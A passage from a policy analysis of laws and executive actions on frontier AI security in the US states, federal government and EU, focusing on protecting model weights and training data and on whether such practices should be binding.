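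New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and publish how they protect their models. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Laws that reward following a framework

Some states offer companies a legal benefit for following NIST's advice. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, offered a comparable defence to companies that followed the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 and had found and corrected the violation.

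These defences do little to protect weights or training data. The Texas law prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves, and Colorado's dealt with discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. Both laws also name the broad frameworks, so a firm could qualify for the defence by keeping good records of its risk decisions, even with little or no protection for its weights.

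Since 2018, a company sued in Ohio over a data breach has been able to defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's CSF or SP 800-53. A state could add the Profile to a list of recognised frameworks. Small firms might then have a better reason to follow it, because doing so could help them if they were sued.

### Can Washington override the states?

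The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws. In a December 2025 order on a national AI policy, the president told the Department of Commerce to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The law firm thought the broadest laws in Colorado and California were the most likely targets. The Justice Department has since intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

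But an executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and Congress has only produced drafts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed blocking some state AI laws for three years in June 2026. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about advanced AI.

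A Senate draft in September would also override state laws but would put more in their place. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Its effect on weight security would depend largely on how courts interpreted the duty of care. Courts often look at what careful companies in an industry normally do, and a published NIST standard would be an obvious place to start. The Profile could so become a benchmark in lawsuits even if no law mentioned it.

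Until Congress passes something, a developer has to assume that SB 53 applies.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes the most direct legal duty to protect models. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

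"Adequate" is about as vague as "proportionate", so the EU published a more detailed voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. A provider that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign is still legally required to have adequate security and must show this by other means, which makes the Code quite different from the Profile.

The Code's chapter on safety and security asks a signatory to define a security goal, which specifies the attackers its measures should stop. These have to include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The signatory then takes measures such as

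- keeping a register of every device and location that holds the weights;
- encrypting the weights in storage and in transit;
- limiting which people and programs can reach them, and reviewing the software they use to do so;
- running background checks on staff who could read or change them;
- checking training data for signs of tampering;
- having outsiders test the security.

A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. A model is exempt if the weights of a more capable model are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

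Most of these measures correspond to items in the Profile, but the Code is firmer. It requires developers to name the attackers they plan for, which the Profile does not, and it specifies things that the Profile leaves open, such as the register of copies.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

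The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. Under the Act as passed, the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to fix a problem, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to

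0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

which is hundreds of times the maximum for one violation in California. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone over a model's cybersecurity yet, so nobody knows how strictly it will interpret "adequate".

### Voluntary review of frontier models in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare.

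The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. The order states that the relevant section does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The framework focuses more on what a model can do than on how its developer protects it. The order mentions security once, making government access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders. These protections are sensible because giving another organisation access to an unreleased model creates another place where someone could misuse or steal it. Outsiders can't check how strong the protections are. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported, and it was still unpublished in October.

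Events soon raised doubts about whether the system was voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. But the whole public lost access, probably because a public service can't easily check every user's nationality. Access returned on 1 July.

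Export controls are legally binding, and a person who wilfully breaks them can face up to 20 years in prison. They don't depend on Executive Order 14409, so the order's disclaimer about licensing didn't prevent Commerce from using them.

Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The government approved a broad release on 8 July, according to Axios reporting cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

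Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent. But an analyst at a right-leaning think tank reached the same view, writing in June in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had created an involuntary system of approval.

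The label seems to describe the pressure on companies fairly. OpenAI had no legal duty to delay GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. The system still lacks most features of a real licence. A licence has published conditions, and an applicant who meets them can expect approval and can appeal if it doesn't come. Under this system, a developer can't read the terms unless the government shares them.

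Nothing public suggests that the government restricted either company's models because of poor weight security, so these cases provide no evidence that a developer can be forced to follow the Profile. But they do show that the government could require better protection of weights as a condition for lifting an export control.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed new voluntary commitments at the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, give the agreement's title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls on their models, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

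Consumer protection law might give the accord some legal effect if a company publicly promised an audit and then misled customers about it. Federal enforcement looks unlikely, however. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC.

### Should the practices be binding?

The main economic argument for binding rules is that developers bear only part of the harm from a stolen or poisoned model, and competition discourages them from spending more on security than their rivals. A binding rule would at least put the same cost on every developer it covers. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks.

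Making the standards mandatory in the United States wouldn't put the same burden on developers in other countries. Lawfare reported that the loudest objection to the draft of Executive Order 14409 was that it would slow American companies in their race with China. This objection is serious for rules that delay a model's release but much weaker for rules on weight security, since an American lead is worth little if a rival can copy the model. A laboratory that finishes three months later but keeps its weights secure may be further ahead than one that finishes first and has them stolen.

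Another objection is that governments don't understand the technology well enough. Trump said that it would be very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He is right about finding a backdoor, but an inspector can check whether two people must approve an export of a model's weights without understanding its internal workings. Banks and power companies already undergo inspections of this kind.

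OMB's complaint about the attestation form is harder to dismiss, because a company that spends its security budget on documents for lawyers has less left for actual protection. Yet M-26-05 contains no evidence that this happened, and Lipner's experience suggests otherwise. The two views may differ because they describe different companies. The form may have been easy to complete for companies with a good security programme, and so changed little there, but expensive for companies without one. Nobody seems to have measured whether the form made software safer, so its withdrawal doesn't prove much about binding rules in general.

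Supporters of voluntary commitments also value their speed and flexibility. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the September accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves questions open. Six companies agreed to the accord on a single day, while Congress has been debating federal AI legislation for years. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. But a company can leave such an agreement just as quickly, and several developers have already weakened earlier promises about pausing development.

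In June 2026, the absence of binding rules didn't protect companies from government pressure. The newsletter Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who called the action against Anthropic "the worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact. The critic suspected that the administration's long feud with Anthropic was the real reason. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a wider pattern of governing by executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking. A developer that fears regulation might still prefer a published rule, which it can read in advance and challenge in court.

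A government may need to act before it can write such a rule. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to combine that power with mandatory disclosure and court review. This arrangement would suit an emergency such as a newly discovered backdoor in a widely used model. For routine matters, such as who may access the weights, the government has time to write rules properly.

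American rules may also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes it as unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections regardless. The problem is greatest for a law that stops a developer from publishing its weights. A law that makes a developer guard weights it wants to keep secret should be easier to defend, because it doesn't restrict any speech the developer wishes to make.

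There are also options between a voluntary Profile and a fully mandatory one. Making all 48 tasks compulsory would be a mistake, since many are too loose to enforce and some make no sense for a small firm. California lets each company write its own plan and then holds the company to it. This approach adapts easily to new threats but rewards companies for promising little. The EU sets a general duty and offers a detailed way to meet it. That seems the better model for weights, because a company can choose its methods but must still protect the weights adequately.

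The case for a strict rule is weaker for training data, because no test can show that a dataset is free of poison. A law could sensibly require developers to record where their data came from and report confirmed tampering. It could also close the gap in California's law by requiring them to report any theft of frontier weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Other developers could then look for the same intruder, and governments would know which models had been stolen.
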